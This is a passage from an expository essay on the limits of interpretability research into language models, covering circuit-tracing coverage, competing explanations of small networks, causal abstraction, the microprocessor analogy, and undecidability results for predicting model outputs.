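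"Working memory" is a reasonable name for what the J-space does during a single forward pass, at least in the Claude models and for the kinds of tasks tested so far. It is less suitable for anything that has to last from one token to the next, because the J-space starts empty at each new position. Unless the model has written the contents down, it has to fetch them from the cache or work them out again.

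## What do these abilities imply about the limits of understanding?

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in Claude's vectors, so even explaining it completely would leave most of the model unexplained. Better tools may reduce that gap, but other limits could remain even with perfect access to a model. Several explanations may fit the same network equally well. Knowing how a model runs programs may not reveal what a given program will do, and some outputs may take as much computation to predict as to produce.

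### How much current methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method for mapping Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The share could be quite different for prompts that users send.

Even a successful map leaves out part of the computation. Where the substitute for the MLPs is inexact, the map contains an error term that nobody can interpret. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced, also doesn't explain attention, so a map can show what a head carried to a position but not why the head attended to that source. This is a serious gap for studying how models run programs, because the model uses attention to find the latest `x`.

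*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports scores for simplified maps of two well-known prompts about capital cities. The average replacement score was 0.53, meaning that about half of the prompt's influence on the answer passed only through interpretable features. Completeness, a more lenient score that also counts partly explained paths, averaged 0.83. These figures are at best a rough indication because they come from only two prompts.

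Coverage may be low only temporarily, and it is already much higher for some narrow tasks. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B preserved 96 per cent of the full model's performance. But language models do many things, and researchers have to find and test each circuit.

More data alone won't solve this. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, speaks of "an embarrassment of data" in a June 2026 Persuasion interview, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while his field can record billions of signals in minutes and then has to make sense of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that a list of what each feature vector represents describes the vectors in isolation, whereas behaviour comes from how they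 interact across layers.

### Several explanations for one network

Suppose that researchers did find a circuit for everything a model does. They might still have found only one of many that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations:

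| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is 1 and the second is 0. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is 1.

Checking which columns the neurons follow is not enough, because a neuron's activity is a continuous number and someone has to decide where 0 ends and 1 begins. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. This neuron computes "A or B" if the dividing line is at 0.3, and "A and B" if it is at 0.7.

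The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of it that each compute XOR perfectly alone, and each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate values when activity is swapped between inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and they found 159 different matches between algorithm and neurons.

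The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also use the same weights for far more tasks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears there should explain why.

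If two explanations of a network both predict what it does and how to change it, an engineer may be happy with either. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same motions. But matching predictions don't settle the hypothesis of improvised working memory, because it is a claim about where a model keeps its results. Two explanations that put the same intermediate result in different places can't both be right about its location, unless the model keeps two copies.

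Stricter tests could narrow the choice between explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit wasn't enough in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule an explanation out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

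The choice becomes even wider if researchers can translate a network's activity however they like before comparing it with an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

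One circuit checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches and compares the results. Another checks the first pair and separately works out the final answer directly from all four objects. The second circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but anyone can calculate this from what it does store. For example, if the first pair doesn't match and the final answer is "not alike", the second pair must match. A translation that includes this calculation makes the second circuit look like the first, even under interventions, although changing a single value may then require changing what several parts of the circuit compute.

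Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions, including that the network is big enough for the algorithm. The most important is that different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer. Each vector therefore identifies its input, so the translation can do whatever part of the algorithm the network doesn't.

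Experiments show that this can happen in practice. The test sentences included "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a powerful non-linear translation, swaps between sentences had the effect the algorithm predicts in 100 per cent of cases, even in models with random weights. Since those models had learned nothing, the translation itself must have learned the task.

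Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, which amount to looking at the vector from a different angle. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear translations became more successful during training, roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes did better than the model itself, so they aren't completely safe either. They could also miss something, because some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that no linear translation can separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

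Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. Philosophers have faced similar problems since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose enough definitions make computation trivial. Geiger and colleagues think it is better to ask which of these descriptions explain anything, and they judge an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child really compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking each pair, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. The translations in the sentence experiment fail this test because they stopped working on sentences with names that weren't in the training sentences.

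This gives some support to the findings about bindings and addition, most of which use linear directions. For example, when Wu and colleagues swapped 10 directions to change a variable's value, the swap itself could have done little of the computing. But it is also a reason for caution about the 7 in the example program, because 7 is 3 plus 4, so even a simple translation can turn a stored 3 into an apparent 7. If a researcher then replaces this 7 with a 9, the translation inserts a 5 in place of the 3, and the model answers 18 although it never computed a 7.

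### The processor and the game

Even a unique and complete explanation of how a model runs programs would leave open what those programs do. The best-known illustration is Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), a study of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers had already photographed the chip, reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording examined the simulation as neuroscientists would examine a brain, treating the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

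"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest, fewer than 400, mattered to only one or two games. These transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need and another didn't, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip works might conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

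Recording activity was just as misleading. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. A probe on a language model can mislead in the same way if it finds a quantity that correlates with the computation but isn't used in it.

Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor and concluded that unlimited data wouldn't be enough to understand a brain. Their chip also illustrates the difference between an interpreter and its program. Engineers know exactly how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, adds two numbers and stores the result. This doesn't explain Donkey Kong, because the rules of the game are in the program. Similarly, Percepta set a transformer's weights so that it runs C programs, but its engineers can't tell from the weights what the next program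 will print.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) applies the distinction between a processor and the process it carries out to the chip study, and asks whether studying the processor is the best way to discover the process. Researchers can sometimes describe the process directly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers in the 1990s grouped the internal vectors of recurrent networks into a few states and worked out the rules for moving between them. The result was a finite automaton that describes what the network does without mentioning its neurons. When a language model runs code, part of the process is even easier to find because the program is in the prompt.

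Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip in their experiment had repeated a single operation, because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Researchers who study language models can isolate an operation by comparing two prompts that differ in one number, and they can exchange a vector instead of destroying it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke by Yuri Lazebnik in which an engineer and a biologist each try to understand a radio. The engineer traces its wiring, while the biologist takes a hundred radios, snips a transistor out of each and notes the buzzing. Because language model researchers can make such controlled changes, their work is closer to the engineer's.

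A blog post with almost the same title as the 2017 study *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* raises the question of whether the brain has a separate layer of software. The same doubt applies to language models, and it weakens the comparison with the chip. A chip runs Donkey Kong exactly as written. A language model's weights contain both the means to follow a program and a memory of familiar programs, which is probably why the models that La Malfa and colleagues tested gave the standard algorithm's result even when given an altered version. Studying the weights can therefore help to predict which programs a model will get wrong, whereas a working chip has no such errors to predict.

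### Why no method can predict every program

The most general argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If a program H could solve it, someone could write a program D that reads any program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would run forever if H outputs yes and stop if H outputs no. When D receives its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong either way, so H can't exist.

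Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. No method can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it prints 14. If a program P prints nothing, one could find out whether it stops by writing a new program that runs P and then prints 14. The new program prints 14 only if P stops, so a reliable test for printing 14 would also solve the halting problem.

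According to the universality theorems, an idealised transformer can run any program from its prompt. No method can predict such a model's output for every prompt, because doing so would require solving the halting problem. It is also impossible to decide, for every prompt, whether the model will ever write a particular word.

### What changes in a real model

Strict undecidability doesn't apply to real models, because their fixed context window and precision allow only a finite number of states. If a model always picks the most likely token, either its reply ends or it returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. In theory, one could find out which by running the model and waiting. But with 100,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, there are 10^500,000 possible texts, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe. Services also cut replies off after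 a certain number of tokens. The undecidability theorems do apply to a model with unlimited external memory.

The halting problem also doesn't arise when a model answers directly, with or without filler tokens, because a single forward pass always ends.

A weaker version of the argument applies to finite computations. Suppose a method could predict, in one minute, the yes-or-no answer of any program that runs for up to an hour. Someone could write a program that applies this method to its own text and then gives the opposite answer. It would finish well within the hour, and the prediction would be wrong. The exact version of this result is called the time hierarchy theorem. It implies that finding out what some programs return takes about as much work as running them.

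Many programs have shortcuts, such as a simple formula that can replace a loop. Even when a program has no shortcut, predicting the model's answer can take less computation than running the model. If the model executes the program correctly, an ordinary computer can produce the same output by running the program itself, and a laptop can run a million simple steps in about a millisecond.

That doesn't work when the model makes mistakes, because the wrong answer depends on the model as well as the program. Knowing the mechanism can help predict these mistakes. Wen and colleagues' account of noisy carries predicts from the digits alone, without running the model, how often a column will go wrong. However, it doesn't predict which digit the model will write.

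### Mechanisms, outputs and properties

These arguments limit three different things that people may mean by understanding a model.

| Aim | Question about the example program | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a mechanism | How does the model get from 3 to 14? | Low coverage and competing explanations |
| Predict an output | What will the model answer to this prompt? | Some programs have no shortcut |
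| Verify a property | Does the model return the latest `x` in every program? | There are too many prompts to test |

People can often predict a model's output, explain it or verify its properties without being able to do all three. Running a model predicts its output perfectly without explaining it. Someone who understands a mechanism may be able to verify a property without predicting any outputs. If a transformer uses Brösamle's exact-match attention to look up `x`, a mathematician can prove that the lookup never returns an old value, even in programs whose output nobody can predict. Rice's theorem allows this because it rules out only a method that works for every program, not a proof about one particular machine.

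Ordinary language models are much harder to verify, because their attention sometimes returns old values. Testing can't replace a proof, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to check. Méloux and colleagues cite work showing that many questions about how networks work internally are computationally hard, and suggest that this may set a fundamental limit on the field.

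### Full reverse engineering or useful parts

Researchers disagree about how complete an understanding they should aim for. Méloux and colleagues describe the traditional aim as reverse engineering, or recovering simple algorithms that people can understand. This assumes that each behaviour has such an algorithm and that a small part of the network carries it out. The approach has worked best on small networks with a single task, such as the one that adds by rotation.

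*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He considered this lack of understanding a cause for concern and essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. The essay describes the current view inside Claude as partial.

Others set more modest aims. Geiger and colleagues argue that whether an explanation is good depends on what its users want to know, and that nearly everyone wants to predict behaviour beyond the cases already observed. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case which translations to allow. Bau reduces most questions about a network to what information it contains and what it uses that information for, both of which can be answered for one task at a time. He also thinks that a model's written reasoning is worth reading, although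 it isn't a complete record of how the model reaches its answers. Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 supports this caution.

The results on calculation and running code favour the modest aims for now, since the convincing explanations all concern narrow tasks. But partial explanations are enough only for some purposes. Without understanding the rest of the model, a researcher can check whether it stores the 7 at an earlier position. To guarantee that the model never returns an old value of `x`, the researcher would also have to rule out interference from every unexplained part.
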